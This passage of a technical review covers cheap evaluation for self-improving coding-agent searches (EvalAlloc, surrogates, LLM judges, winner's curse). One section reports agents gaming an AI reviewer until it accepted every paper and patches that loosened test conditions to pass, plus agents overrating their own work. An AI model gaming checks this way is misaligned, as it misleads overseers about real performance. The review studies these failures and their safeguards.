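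### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When agents A and B each attempt k tasks, the difference between their solve rates has this variance:

Var(A − B) = ( σ²_A + σ²_B − 2 Cov(A, B) ) / k

Here σ² is the variance of a single result, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two agents tend to solve the same tasks. If they attempt separately drawn tasks, the covariance is zero.

Suppose that out of every 100 tasks, agents A and B both solve 40, A alone solves 10, B alone solves 5, and neither solves 45. A's solve rate is 50% and B's is 45%. The per-task variances are 0.25 and 0.2475, and the covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.175. If each agent runs on 60 separate tasks and a coin toss settles ties, the difference in their measured solve rates has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points, and B comes out ahead about 29% of the time. With 60 shared tasks, the standard error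 falls to 5.0 points and B comes out ahead about 16% of the time. Separate sets would need about 200 tasks per agent to reach the same standard error.

Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. If both agents' results vary equally, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's own example gives a reduction of a third at that correlation, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12.)

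Randomness in the runs limits the benefit of sharing tasks. In Miller's evenly spread case, the results of two copies of the same agent would have a correlation of only one third. For the Devstral 2 agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the correlation would be about 0.75, so the 0.70 in the example above is plausible for a parent and a child that differ by one tool.

To use the formula, a search has to store every candidate's result on every task, because the covariance can't be calculated from totals alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the task, both scores and the identity of the run, then reporting the average difference with its standard error.

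### How EvalAlloc works

Luo and colleagues tested EvalAlloc on scaffolds that answer questions, check claims or follow instructions by calling a fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the scaffolds, so the candidates don't rewrite themselves. Each search makes 80 candidates and has 300 tasks for guiding the search and choosing the winner. About 300 held-out tasks measure the result. The method has five steps:

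1. The first ten working candidates attempt all 300 tasks.
2. EvalAlloc picks the 54 tasks that split those ten candidates most evenly. These form a shared core.
3. Each later candidate attempts the core and six more tasks chosen for it, 60 in all.
4. A statistical model predicts the candidate's results on the other 240 tasks. The search uses the combined score to update its archive and choose parents.
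5. When the search ends, successive halving picks the winner, running only tasks that a candidate has not already attempted.

The second step uses p(1−p), where p is the share of candidates that solve a task. This quantity is largest when half of them do. EvalAlloc estimates it from the ten results, subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty, and multiplies by four. A task scores 0.73 if five of the ten candidates solved it, 0.47 if three did, 0.03 if one did, and −0.16 if none did.

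This score depends only on how many candidates solved a task, not on which ones. A task that every candidate has a 50% chance of solving would therefore look highly informative. Luo and colleagues ran the model at temperature zero, which limits the problem, but coding agents vary from run to run even at that setting.

The model in the fourth step comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A response model, as Luo and colleagues call it, gives the probability that candidate c solves task i:

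q = σ( μ + η_i + b_c + u_i · v_c )

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, μ is a constant, η_i describes how easy the task is, and b_c describes how able the candidate is. The last term multiplies two short lists of numbers, which lets a candidate be better at some kinds of task than at others. EvalAlloc fits the model to the 3,000 warm-up results and then freezes the task values. For each later candidate, it estimates only b_c and the two numbers in v_c.

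Suppose a candidate solves 33 of its 60 tasks, and the predicted probabilities for the other 240 add up to 180. Its estimated score is 213 out of 300, or 71%. Its raw score of 55% would be lower than a warm-up candidate's 70% on all 300 tasks, but only because the core leaves out the easy tasks.

The four rounds of successive halving extend testing to the first 30, 60, 120 and then all 300 tasks in one random order, and keep 30, 15, 8 and 1 of the candidates respectively. The last eight have attempted every task, so the final choice uses only measured results. In the second and third rounds, EvalAlloc corrects for candidates having attempted different tasks. If the response model predicts 55% on the tasks a candidate has attempted and 62% on all 300, the method raises the candidate's score by up to about seven points, and by less if the predictions have matched real results poorly.

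This correction is not applied in the first round. Warm-up candidates enter that round with scores on all 300 tasks, so they have an advantage if the core is harder than average. The harm is limited because they can take at most ten of the 30 places.

With 80 working candidates, the task runs add up roughly as follows:

| Stage | Candidates | New task runs |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up on 300 tasks | 10 | 3,000 |
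| Search on 60 tasks each | 70 | 4,200 |
| Halving, round 1 | 80 | 1,700 |
| Halving, round 2 | 30 | 700 |
| Halving, round 3 | 15 | 700 |
| Halving, round 4 | 8 | 1,200 |
| Total | | 11,500 |

Testing every candidate on every task would take 24,000 tests. EvalAlloc runs about 48% of that number, and uses about 37% of the tests it runs to make the final choice.

### The replay of 24 searches

To find out which tasks candidates should share, Luo and colleagues ran 24 searches and tested every candidate on all 300 tasks. They then replayed the searches with most results hidden, keeping all the results for the first ten candidates and 60 for each of the others.

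The replay had two main measures. The first was how often the reduced scores correctly ordered a close pair, meaning two candidates at most 3 points apart on the full 300 tasks. The second was how much worse, on average, the ten candidates that looked best were than the actual best ten.

| Tasks for each later candidate | Score used | Close pairs in the right order | Shortfall of the apparent top ten |
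|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, informative | Response model | 73.2% | 0.43 points |
| Shared, informative | Raw average | 69.8% | 1.02 points |
| Separate draws, informative | Response model | 67.4% | 0.56 points |
| Shared, random | Response model | 64.9% | 0.71 points |
| Separate draws, random | Response model | 62.6% | 0.78 points |

Here, the choice of tasks matters more than whether candidates share them. Giving candidates the same random tasks instead of separate random draws raises accuracy on close pairs by 2.3 percentage points, and switching to shared informative tasks adds another 8.3. Even the best version is far from reliable, since a coin toss would get 50% of close pairs right.

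The effect of sharing informative tasks is harder to isolate. In the version with separate draws, each candidate got 60 tasks drawn from the 120 most informative, so its tasks were less informative on average than the shared ones. This difference may explain some of the 5.8-point gap between the two versions.

The response model is useful mainly because it puts all the scores on one scale. Raw averages rank the candidates just as well overall (their rank correlation with the full scores is 0.865, compared with 0.862 for the model). But raw averages more than double the shortfall in the top ten, because they mix warm-up candidates scored on all tasks with later ones scored on hard tasks.

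The replay probably makes every version look better than it is, because the 60 visible results also count toward the 300-task score used as the right answer. It measures how well a small test predicts a larger one that contains it. The full experiments address performance on new tasks.

### Scores on held-out tasks

Luo and colleagues ran new searches with two evolution frameworks, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks: HotpotQA and DROP (answering questions from text), HoVer (checking claims) and IFBench (following instructions). They ran each combination three times. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, with the number of task runs used shown as a percentage of 300 task runs for every candidate. Full testing used only 84% in ShinkaEvolve because programs that fail to load use no task runs.

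| Method | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost | AdaEvolve score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing, last working candidate returned | 50.4% | 0% | 59.1% | 0% |
| No testing during the search, halving at the end | 67.8% | 22% | 64.0% | 23% |
| Random half of the tasks for each candidate | 69.1% | 42% | 68.9% | 49% |
| Cascade | 69.5% | 47% | 70.1% | 56% |
| Full testing | 69.7% | 84% | 70.9% | 99% |
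| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 44% | 72.3% | 46% |

EvalAlloc has a higher average score than full testing on each of the eight combinations of framework and benchmark. But the scores vary so much between runs that this is weak evidence of a real advantage. On HoVer with ShinkaEvolve, for example, EvalAlloc led full testing by 0.1 points, while its three runs had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Its average lead is 1.1 points (standard error 1.4) in ShinkaEvolve, 1.4 points (standard error 1.9) in AdaEvolve, and 1.2 points (standard error 1.2) when the two are pooled. These standard errors treat the runs as independent.

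There is also no obvious reason for EvalAlloc to do better. Full testing returns the candidate with the best score on all 300 tasks, and EvalAlloc ranks its finalists on the same 300, so given the same candidates it can at best match full testing on those tasks. A real lead on held-out tasks would have to come from sparse feedback leading the search to better candidates, which is possible but odd. The results do make it unlikely that EvalAlloc lowers performance by more than a point or so, which is useful because it needs only half the task runs.

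EvalAlloc compares more favourably with random testing, leading by 2.5 points on average (standard error 1.2) at about the same cost.

The cascade tests each candidate on 20% of the tasks and runs the rest only if the score would rank in the top quarter. In AdaEvolve, this took 56% as much testing as running every candidate on all the tasks, which implies that about 45% of candidates passed. More than a quarter probably passed because new candidates are ranked against older, weaker ones, as in asynchronous halving.

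### Guiding the search and choosing the winner

The two versions without feedback help show how much of the benefit of testing comes from the final choice rather than from guiding the search. In ShinkaEvolve, halving at the end raised the score from 50.4% to 67.8%, which closed 90% of the gap between no testing and full testing. In AdaEvolve, it closed only 41%. A careful final choice can therefore recover much of what an unguided search loses, but how much depends on the search.

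The 90% is partly due to the low starting point, since simply returning the last working candidate can produce a terrible one. On HotpotQA with ShinkaEvolve, the three untested runs averaged 46% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which fits two programs near 70% and one at zero. Testing on even a few tasks would have caught a program that scored zero.

Luo and colleagues also removed parts of EvalAlloc one at a time, again with ShinkaEvolve and three runs per benchmark:

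| Version | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 43.8% |
| Without the final halving | 69.1% | 27.4% |
| Without the response model | 69.7% | 44.2% |
| With random tasks in place of informative ones | 67.9% | 43.4% |

The test of the final halving is the cleanest, because it reused the same searches and changed only which candidate they returned. Without the halving, the score fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The halving used about 16% of the budget that full testing would need, and Luo and colleagues found that applying it to just the top 30 candidates gave most of the benefit with a smaller budget.

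The other two versions needed new searches, so chance affects their results more. The version without the response model did better than EvalAlloc on DROP and IFBench and worse on HotpotQA and HoVer. HoVer is the noisiest of the four, and without it both versions average 70.2%. The evidence that the response model improves the final result on these benchmarks is therefore very weak, although the model clearly helped in the replay.

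The version with random tasks scored lowest, 1.2 points below the simple baseline that tests each candidate on a random half of the tasks. It used about the same budget as the baseline, which had no shared core or final halving. Sharing 60 random tasks may guide a search less well than drawing 150 separately for each candidate, or this difference may also be within the noise.

Testing more during the search didn't clearly help. On DROP with ShinkaEvolve, Luo and colleagues varied the search budget from 20% to 40% of full testing. The 30% setting scored highest, and 20% did about as well. Candidates improved mostly in the early rounds. Random partial testing produced candidates close in quality to those from full testing, while searches without feedback improved little.

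A final halving adds little when full testing has already given every candidate 300 results. A separate final stage is more useful when feedback during the search is sparser. For searches of this kind, using about a third of the task runs for the final stage is a sensible starting point.

### What the savings are worth in money

Halving the number of task runs doesn't necessarily halve token use. In ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% as many task runs as full testing but 65% as many tokens. In the fully tested searches, better candidates tended to use more tokens per task, and the 60 tasks with the most varied results used 8 to 13% more than average. EvalAlloc concentrates its runs on these candidates and tasks. In AdaEvolve, it used 47% as many task runs and 45% as many tokens, but one full-testing search on HoVer used an unusually large number of tokens, which made EvalAlloc's reduction in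 tokens look larger.

Half of full testing could still be far too expensive for coding agents. At the DGM's average of $5.83 per SWE-bench task, the warm-up alone would cost about $17,500, compared with $22,000 for the entire DGM search. All 11,500 task runs would cost about $67,000. A smaller task pool would reduce these costs proportionally, but with 60 tasks instead of 300, each later candidate would attempt only 12.

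Nobody has tested EvalAlloc on such agents. Luo and colleagues tried other models, with GPT-OSS-120B as the writer on IFBench and Llama 3.1 8B answering the questions on DROP. EvalAlloc remained competitive with full testing in both cases, but the ranking of the methods changed with the models.

### Small subsets made for leaderboards

The idea of replacing a benchmark with a few well-chosen tasks predates agent search. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, to 100 questions. They fitted a response model to the published results of about 300 language models and grouped questions that called for similar abilities. They kept the most typical question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. The estimated scores of newer models were off by about 2 points on average.

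Maia Polo and colleagues' 100 questions are meant to represent the whole test, including its easy and very hard parts, so that the estimated score is accurate. EvalAlloc's 54 core tasks are deliberately unrepresentative, because tasks that they all solve don't help to rank the candidates. EvalAlloc also has to fit its model to ten candidates, whereas Maia Polo and colleagues had hundreds of models.

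SWE-bench Verified Mini, the DGM's second-stage set, was also meant to be representative. Its 50 tasks come from only two of the 12 projects. A random draw would almost certainly include more, although Princeton HAL calls Mini a random subset. The documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, matches Weng and colleagues' description. It also says Mini needs 5 GB of storage instead of the full set's 130 GB, which may explain why the tasks come from so few projects.

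A score from 50 tasks is noisy, wherever the tasks come from. On Princeton HAL's leaderboard, two runs of the same agent with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68%, a difference of seven tasks.

A smaller subset can still rank agents well if their scores are far apart. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied eight agent benchmarks and kept only tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This applies EvalAlloc's p(1−p) reasoning as a simple cut-off. It reduced Mini from 50 tasks to 21, typically saving about $95 per agent. The rank correlation with the 50-task scores was 0.92 for new agents and 0.90 for agents whose scaffold was not used to choose the tasks.

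Across the benchmarks, the best methods for choosing tasks ranked about 90% of agent pairs correctly, even for unfamiliar scaffolds. Their predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable for unfamiliar scaffolds, explaining 65% of the variation compared with 90% for new agents in general. These methods are therefore adequate for a search that only needs to rank its candidates, but reporting progress requires more accurate scores.

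The 90% is much higher than EvalAlloc's 73% mainly because the pairs are easier. Agents on the Mini leaderboard score from 0 to 72%, whereas EvalAlloc's figure covers only candidates within 3 points of each other. A search spends much of its time on close pairs, so leaderboard results are weak evidence of how well 21 tasks would work there. Random 21-task subsets of Mini had an average correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the original 21 tasks, but the worst subset's was only 0.70.

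### Do the tasks that separate early candidates still separate later ones?

EvalAlloc chooses nine tenths of its tasks based on the results of the first ten candidates and never replaces those tasks. In a successful search, later candidates are better, so some of the tasks become too easy.

A simple response model roughly estimates how much information the core tasks lose as candidates improve. Suppose the average solve rate rises from 20% to 50%, as it did in the DGM's SWE-bench search, and the odds of solving every task rise by the same factor of four. A core task that half the early candidates solved is now solved 80% of the time. Its p(1−p) falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so it still provides about two thirds as much information as the best possible task. The best tasks are now the ones that a fifth of early candidates solved, and EvalAlloc's penalty for uncertainty would have kept most of those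 out of the core. If the average rose from 20% to 80%, candidates would solve the core tasks 94% of the time, and those tasks would provide less than a quarter as much information as the best ones.

A fixed core is therefore adequate when agents improve moderately, but poor when they improve dramatically. Luo and colleagues' searches improved mostly in their early rounds, which suits a fixed core. The replay's 73% is also an average over whole searches, so the figure could be lower towards the end.

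The response model has a related weakness, because it learns from early candidates and then has to predict the scores of later, better ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this situation for language models on 19 benchmarks. Each method estimated a new model's score from 50 of its results and the full results of older models. The table shows the average error.

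| Method | New models similar to the old | New models better than the old |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random tasks | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Regression on 50 random tasks | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Response model (P-IRT, from tinyBenchmarks) | 3.5 points | 5.1 points |
| Random average with a correction from predictions | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

When the new models were better than any the methods had learned from, the regression did terribly and the response model did slightly worse than a plain average. Only the last method, which starts from measured results and uses predictions only to adjust them, kept an advantage. EvalAlloc does much the same in the middle rounds of its halving. It relies on its response model most during the search, where an error may lead to a poor choice of parent, and not at all in the last round. That seems sensible, since the response model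 can be unreliable.

New scaffolds could cause more trouble than new models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates the sources of variation in agent benchmarks and estimates an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models in which tasks they solve. Changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising the total. An agent rewritten with a new search tool might solve tasks that none of the first ten candidates could, and the gain would not show up on a core without those tasks.

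The obvious remedy is to update the shared tasks, and researchers have tried this with prompts, which take less compute to test. *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes SESS, which picks one fixed set of examples in advance. *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes IPOMP, which instead replaces redundant examples as results come in. *Select Smarter, Not More* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further with POES, which uses a response model to find examples that separate the two best current prompts. POES also adds a term that keeps the set varied, and it swaps about three of the 20 examples each round.

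On 27 reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, POES averaged 89.3%, compared with 83.3% for IPOMP, 81.7% for SESS and 80.9% for a fixed random set. Swapping a few examples did at least as well as choosing a new set every round on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. The ranking of the methods is consistent with useful examples changing over time. But two batches of POES runs with the same number of examples on the same four tasks averaged 95.5% and 87.5%. This 8-point difference exceeds the 6-point lead over IPOMP, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

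For agents, Ndzomga suggests keeping a fixed set of tasks, occasionally running the full benchmark to check it, and selecting new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. He also warns that a sudden jump in ability can make the chosen tasks obsolete faster than gradual progress does.

A search can also choose tasks without using any candidate's results. *Scales++* (2025) selects questions by the kinds of thinking they require. It predicted scores on a large leaderboard to within 3.2 points from 0.25% of the questions. An agent search could use something similar to avoid the warm-up, although those questions were for language models, not tasks for agents. SWE-bench Verified also has public results from more than a hundred agents, which could supply a first core without any new runs. But those agents use many different models, so a task that separates them may be trivial or impossible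 for all the candidates in one search.

Any change to the shared tasks also adds a cost that is very small in prompt searches. Old agents stay in the archive as possible parents, but their scores come from the old tasks. In an archive of 40 coding agents, replacing ten tasks and running every agent on the new ones takes 400 task runs. At the DGM's prices, that costs about $2,300, as much as testing six or seven new agents on 60 tasks each. Predicting the missing results with a response model costs less, but its predictions are least reliable in this situation.

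EvalAlloc's final halving gives some protection against an outdated core, because it adds tasks in random order and can keep a candidate that scored too low on the core. But it comes too late for the search to choose that candidate as a parent and produce descendants from it.

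## Can candidates be ranked before any task is run?

An even cheaper first stage would predict a candidate's score from its code alone, so that the search tests only the most promising proposals. At the DGM's prices, writing eight children and testing them all on 60 tasks costs about $2,850, while writing eight and testing only one costs about $400. Engineers call such a predictor a surrogate because it stands in for an expensive measurement. As Xie, Xu and Jiang recount in *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), evolutionary search used surrogates long before coding agents existed, and researchers who automate neural network design use them to avoid training every design.

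### A linear predictor

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tested a very simple surrogate on a very simple scaffold, which consists of a system prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs unit tests and retries once. The predicted solve rate of a proposed edit is

v = w₀R + w₁e₁ + … + w₈e₈ + b

where R is the parent's solve rate and e₁ to e₈ are eight numbers that summarise the edit. An embedding model turns the text of the edit into 1,536 numbers, and a random projection compresses these to eight. Nobody designed the eight numbers to capture anything in particular, such as the length of the edit or the tool it adds. The search works like this:

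1. Before the search starts, a language model writes 96 edits to the starting scaffold and its first children. Each edited scaffold attempts the same 16 tasks four times.
2. Least squares fits the weights to the measured solve rates, and the weights then stay fixed.
3. At each of 24 steps, the model writes eight proposals based on the best four agents so far. Only the proposal with the highest predicted score gets tested, on 64 Polyglot tasks or 48 from HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python exercises.
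4. The search returns the agent that solved the most of those tasks.

Darzi and colleagues compared this with a version that uses only the parent's solve rate and with a search that chooses parents as the HGM does. Each search used 9,280 task runs on Polyglot and 8,496 on HumanEval+. The table gives average solve rates on held-out tasks over twelve runs.

| | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, GPT-4o | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
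|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 81.2% | 82.3% | 22.0% | 57.4% |
| Best of the 96 edits | 82.8% | 85.1% | 24.2% | 60.6% |
| Parent's rate alone | 84.2% | 85.3% | 23.0% | 60.4% |
| HGM-style selection | 85.1% | 86.5% | 25.7% | 64.0% |
| Full predictor | 87.0% | 86.6% | 28.4% | 65.2% |

On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the full predictor beat the parent's rate alone by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.0). It beat HGM-style selection by 1.9 points, but that interval (−0.9 to 4.7) includes zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it beat the parent's rate by 1.3 points (−0.8 to 3.3) and HGM-style selection by 0.1.

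Darzi and colleagues give no intervals for Polyglot. If the runs are independent, their standard deviations imply a standard error of 1.4 to 1.8 points for each difference. The predictor's leads of about 5 points over the parent's rate are then too large to be luck, but its leads of 1.2 and 2.7 points over HGM-style selection could be luck. Averaged over all four columns, its lead over HGM-style selection is 1.5 points with a standard error of about 0.7, so the predictor probably has a small advantage.

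That advantage is over a simplified HGM, which tests every child on the full set of 64 or 48 tasks. The real HGM allots task runs one at a time, and its rule would have created about 240 agents from the Polyglot budget instead of 144. The comparison therefore tests only against HGM's way of choosing parents.

The predictor ranks edits poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34 between its scores and the measured solve rates in cross-validation. Even a weak predictor helps when there are eight proposals to choose from. If their quality follows a normal distribution, the best of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a predictor with a correlation of 0.25 gains about a quarter of that. The first step of the search is the cleanest test, because all eight proposals have the same parent and the predictor can tell them apart only by the eight code numbers. At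 that step, the predictor's choice scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher on held-out tasks than an arbitrary choice.

The larger problem is that calibration requires so many task runs. On Polyglot, testing the 96 edits and their parents took 7,680 of the 9,280 task runs, or 83%. At the DGM's SWE-bench prices, those runs would cost about $45,000, twice as much as the whole DGM search. A later search that reused the weights would need only 1,600 task runs, but Darzi and colleagues fitted new weights for every search, so nobody knows whether old ones would work. All 96 edits are also within two generations of the starting scaffold, and the predictions could get worse in later generations.

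### Asking a language model to read the code

A language model can judge code without any calibration. In SIFT, the search method of Fu and colleagues, a new agent first has to pass a four-task check that removes broken agents. A judge model then compares its code with that of up to ten strong agents in the archive, without seeing any test results. The Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, turns the wins and losses into a strength θ for each agent:

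P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

SIFT uses the resulting ranking, together with measured accuracy, to choose parents and to decide which agents to test first. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while testing one agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs $6.

The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.40 with measured Polyglot accuracy when the judge was given only the starting code and the list of changes, and 0.68 when it was given the full source files. This is far better than the linear predictor, though an archive of varied agents may be easier to rank than a batch of small edits.

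On Terminal-Bench, the top-scoring agent in the search solved 19 of 50 tasks, and the agent the judge preferred solved 18. Over three runs on all 89 tasks, the judge's choice averaged 36.7% and the top scorer 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge had noticed that the top scorer's main new feature, which checks solutions before submitting them, was switched off by default, a fault that the search scores did not reveal. This was one search, but the 8.6-point gap is larger than randomness in the runs would usually produce.

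Xie and colleagues use predictions to improve a proposal instead of ranking it against others. They added a forecaster to the *Hyperagents* system, in which agents also rewrite the part of themselves that writes new agents. The forecaster is a language model that estimates how a proposed change will affect each task. If the predicted score is lower than the parent's, the agent writing the change receives the forecast and can revise once. The search then tests the child regardless of the forecast.

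On Polyglot, after 40 generations, the median gain on 166 held-out tasks was 13.3 points with the forecaster and 5.4 without it. The best score found so far, averaged over the search, was 46% higher with the forecaster, but only 10.9% higher with equal token budgets, so much of the difference came from using more tokens. Polyglot is a difficult case for this method because its tasks take little compute to run. Forecasts would add proportionally less to the compute needed for a SWE-bench search.

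### Searching without benchmark scores

Ren and colleagues designed a search, ELITE, that uses no benchmark results at all. Searches without feedback improved little in Luo and colleagues' experiments, but ELITE has something to replace the scores: a language model inspects the code. Each of its ten rounds has five steps:

1. The model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
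2. It builds each improvement separately on a copy of the same parent.
3. Automatic checks reject versions that don't compile, can't load their tools or change files they shouldn't.
4. The model compares the remaining versions, decides which improvements fit together, and writes one new agent that combines them.
5. The new agent replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks, including scripted tests of its main loop.

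In one round, for example, one version reported whether a shell command had failed but timed out on long output. Another could read long output but didn't report failures. The combined agent could read long output and report failures.

The table adds ELITE to the comparison of the DGM and the HGM with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Results are averages over three searches per method. ELITE used none of the three task sets, whereas the DGM and the HGM searched on SWE-bench Pro.

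| | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |

ELITE came within two tasks of the HGM on SWE-bench Pro and did better on the other two benchmarks. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified was only four tasks, but it was consistent, with ELITE's runs scoring 72 to 74% and the HGM's scoring 62 to 68%. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE scored 45.6% on SWE-bench Pro, again slightly behind both, and led on the other two benchmarks.

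Part of this success may come from an easy starting point. After one search had finished, Ren and colleagues tested the seven versions from its first successful round on SWE-bench Pro. Six scored between 76.7 and 83.3%, compared with 60% for their parent, and the combined agent scored 81.7%. Any of those six would have improved on the parent, so the model mainly had to avoid the seventh, which scored 3.3%. Later rounds added only 5 points, and two of the agents that ELITE accepted were worse than the ones they replaced.

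In a harder test, ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5. It raised the score from 71.7 to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70 to 78% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72 to 78% on Polyglot. These gains of seven, four and three tasks come from a single search, but they suggest that the method can improve an established agent as well as a crude one.

ELITE still depends on running code, though not on benchmark tasks. Without the automatic checks, the final agents scored 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3% on the three benchmarks, lower than the starting agent on each. Benchmark scores are still useful when the aim is to do well on one benchmark. In a variant that tested all seven versions on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best, the final agent scored 91.7% on that benchmark, but 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. This variant needed 210 task runs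 per round, and Ren and colleagues ran it only once.

### Reviewing the patches an agent writes

The AI reviewer in the Red Queen Gödel Machine can only work after an agent has attempted a task and produced a patch. It reads the task description and the patch, then accepts or rejects the patch without seeing the hidden tests. This gives the search a second verdict on each attempt, and a review takes less compute than another attempt would.

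Iacob and colleagues report that the best Polyglot agent solved 71.7% of 166 held-out tasks, compared with 69.9% for the search without an evolving reviewer, a difference of three tasks. The 7-point lead on DeepSWE is two tasks out of 28.

The reviewers' verdicts probably did not produce even the DeepSWE lead. When Iacob and colleagues compared the verdicts with the test results, they found that every reviewer before the last had accepted more than 80% of the failing patches. The last accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. The search produced its winning agent while one of the earlier, lenient reviewers was in place, so it could have gained very little information from the verdicts. Iacob and colleagues suggest that work on reviewing may also have improved the coder directly, because 83% of the accepted code changes altered code that the coder and reviewer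 share or changed both roles. The lead could also be due to chance, since there were so few tasks.

### Can a search learn to please its judge?

An agent can satisfy a predictor or judge without getting better at its tasks, and a search that relies on the judge will favour such agents. In the clearest example, Iacob and colleagues had agents write scientific papers that were scored only by an AI reviewer. When the reviewer stayed fixed, it ended up accepting all 75 validation papers. In a related search, the reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones.

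Their main safeguard is a set of examples with known answers, such as real conference decisions for papers or test results for code. The reviewer stays fixed for a period, and a challenger can replace it only by scoring higher on the reviewer's objective, which includes these examples. The search then deletes the old reviewer's verdicts so that scores from different reviewers don't mix. For papers and DeepSWE patches, it also rewards new reviewers for rejecting work that the old one accepted. This produced a paper reviewer that accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human papers. But the method counts every AI-written paper the old reviewer accepted as a mistake, including any good ones. The new reviewer's decisions also matched real conference decisions less often, 80% of the time compared with 84% before.

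The risk is smaller in Darzi and colleagues' search, because the model that writes the edits never receives the predicted scores and the search tests every edit it selects. The risk is greater with Xie and colleagues' forecaster, because the agent receives the forecast and can revise its code to get a better one. Xie and colleagues allow only one revision, always test the child, and replace the forecaster only if the new version predicts later results better. New versions had a lower prediction error in 19 of 28 comparisons, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

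Fu and colleagues found a more direct form of cheating, in which some proposed patches relaxed the test conditions, for example by allowing more time or retries. The researchers blocked such patches by restricting which files an agent could change. Any search needs this protection, whether or not it uses a judge.

ELITE has no score for an agent to inflate, but it also can't detect code that looks good and performs badly. The same model writes the improvements and judges them, and models can overrate their own work. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), where AI agents design computer hardware, the agents overestimated their submitted design in 65% of the runs that allowed a comparison. Testing ELITE's final agent would be a cheap precaution, since 60 task runs would cost about $2 at the prices Ren and colleagues paid, compared with $8 for the search.

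## How far do small evaluation sets overstate the gains they select?

A search can report inflated scores even when it grades its agents with hidden tests, because it returns the agent that scored best, and part of that agent's score is usually luck. This effect, called the winner's curse, is worst when a search compares many candidates on few tasks, as low-compute searches do. The selection set is the set of tasks that determine which candidates survive, and held-out tasks are those the search never uses to choose anything. The overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out tasks.

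### The best of several equal candidates

Suppose a parent has four children, and all four are exactly as good as it is. Each child's measured gain is then pure noise. For any one child it averages zero, but the highest of the four is usually positive. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of K equal candidates has an expected overstatement of

σ × κ_K

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal values. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. Because κ grows slowly, going from four candidates to 100 raises the overstatement only about 2.4 times.

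Only noise that differs between candidates inflates the selected gain, because an easy set of tasks raises every candidate's score. This noise has a standard error of σ = √(v/n), where n is the number of tasks and v is the noise variance per task. If two equally good candidates get different results on one task in ten, v is 0.05. On 16 tasks, σ is then 5.6 percentage points, and the highest-scoring of four such candidates appears, on average, 5.8 points better than it is. On 256 tasks, the overstatement is 1.4 points.

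### When the candidates really differ

Real differences reduce the overstatement, because the best score then partly reflects merit. Suppose the children's true gains have a standard deviation of s. The measured gains have a variance of s² + σ², and the real part of the winner's lead over the average child is the fraction

h = s² / (s² + σ²)

This fraction, h, is called the shrinkage factor because multiplying the measured lead by it gives a fair estimate of the true lead. The expected overstatement becomes (1 − h) × κ_K × √(s² + σ²). The table gives the results for four children with s = 5 points and the same noise as before.

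| | 16 tasks | 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's measured lead over the average child | 7.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Real part of the lead | 3.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Overstatement | 4.3 points | 0.4 points |

The larger set gives a more accurate score and also tends to pick a better child.

The mathematics is older than self-improving agents. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied decisions in which someone picks the option with the highest estimated value and is then disappointed, and they called the effect the optimizer's curse. Animal breeders have long used the same shrinkage formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapted the mathematics to language models that rewrite their own instructions.

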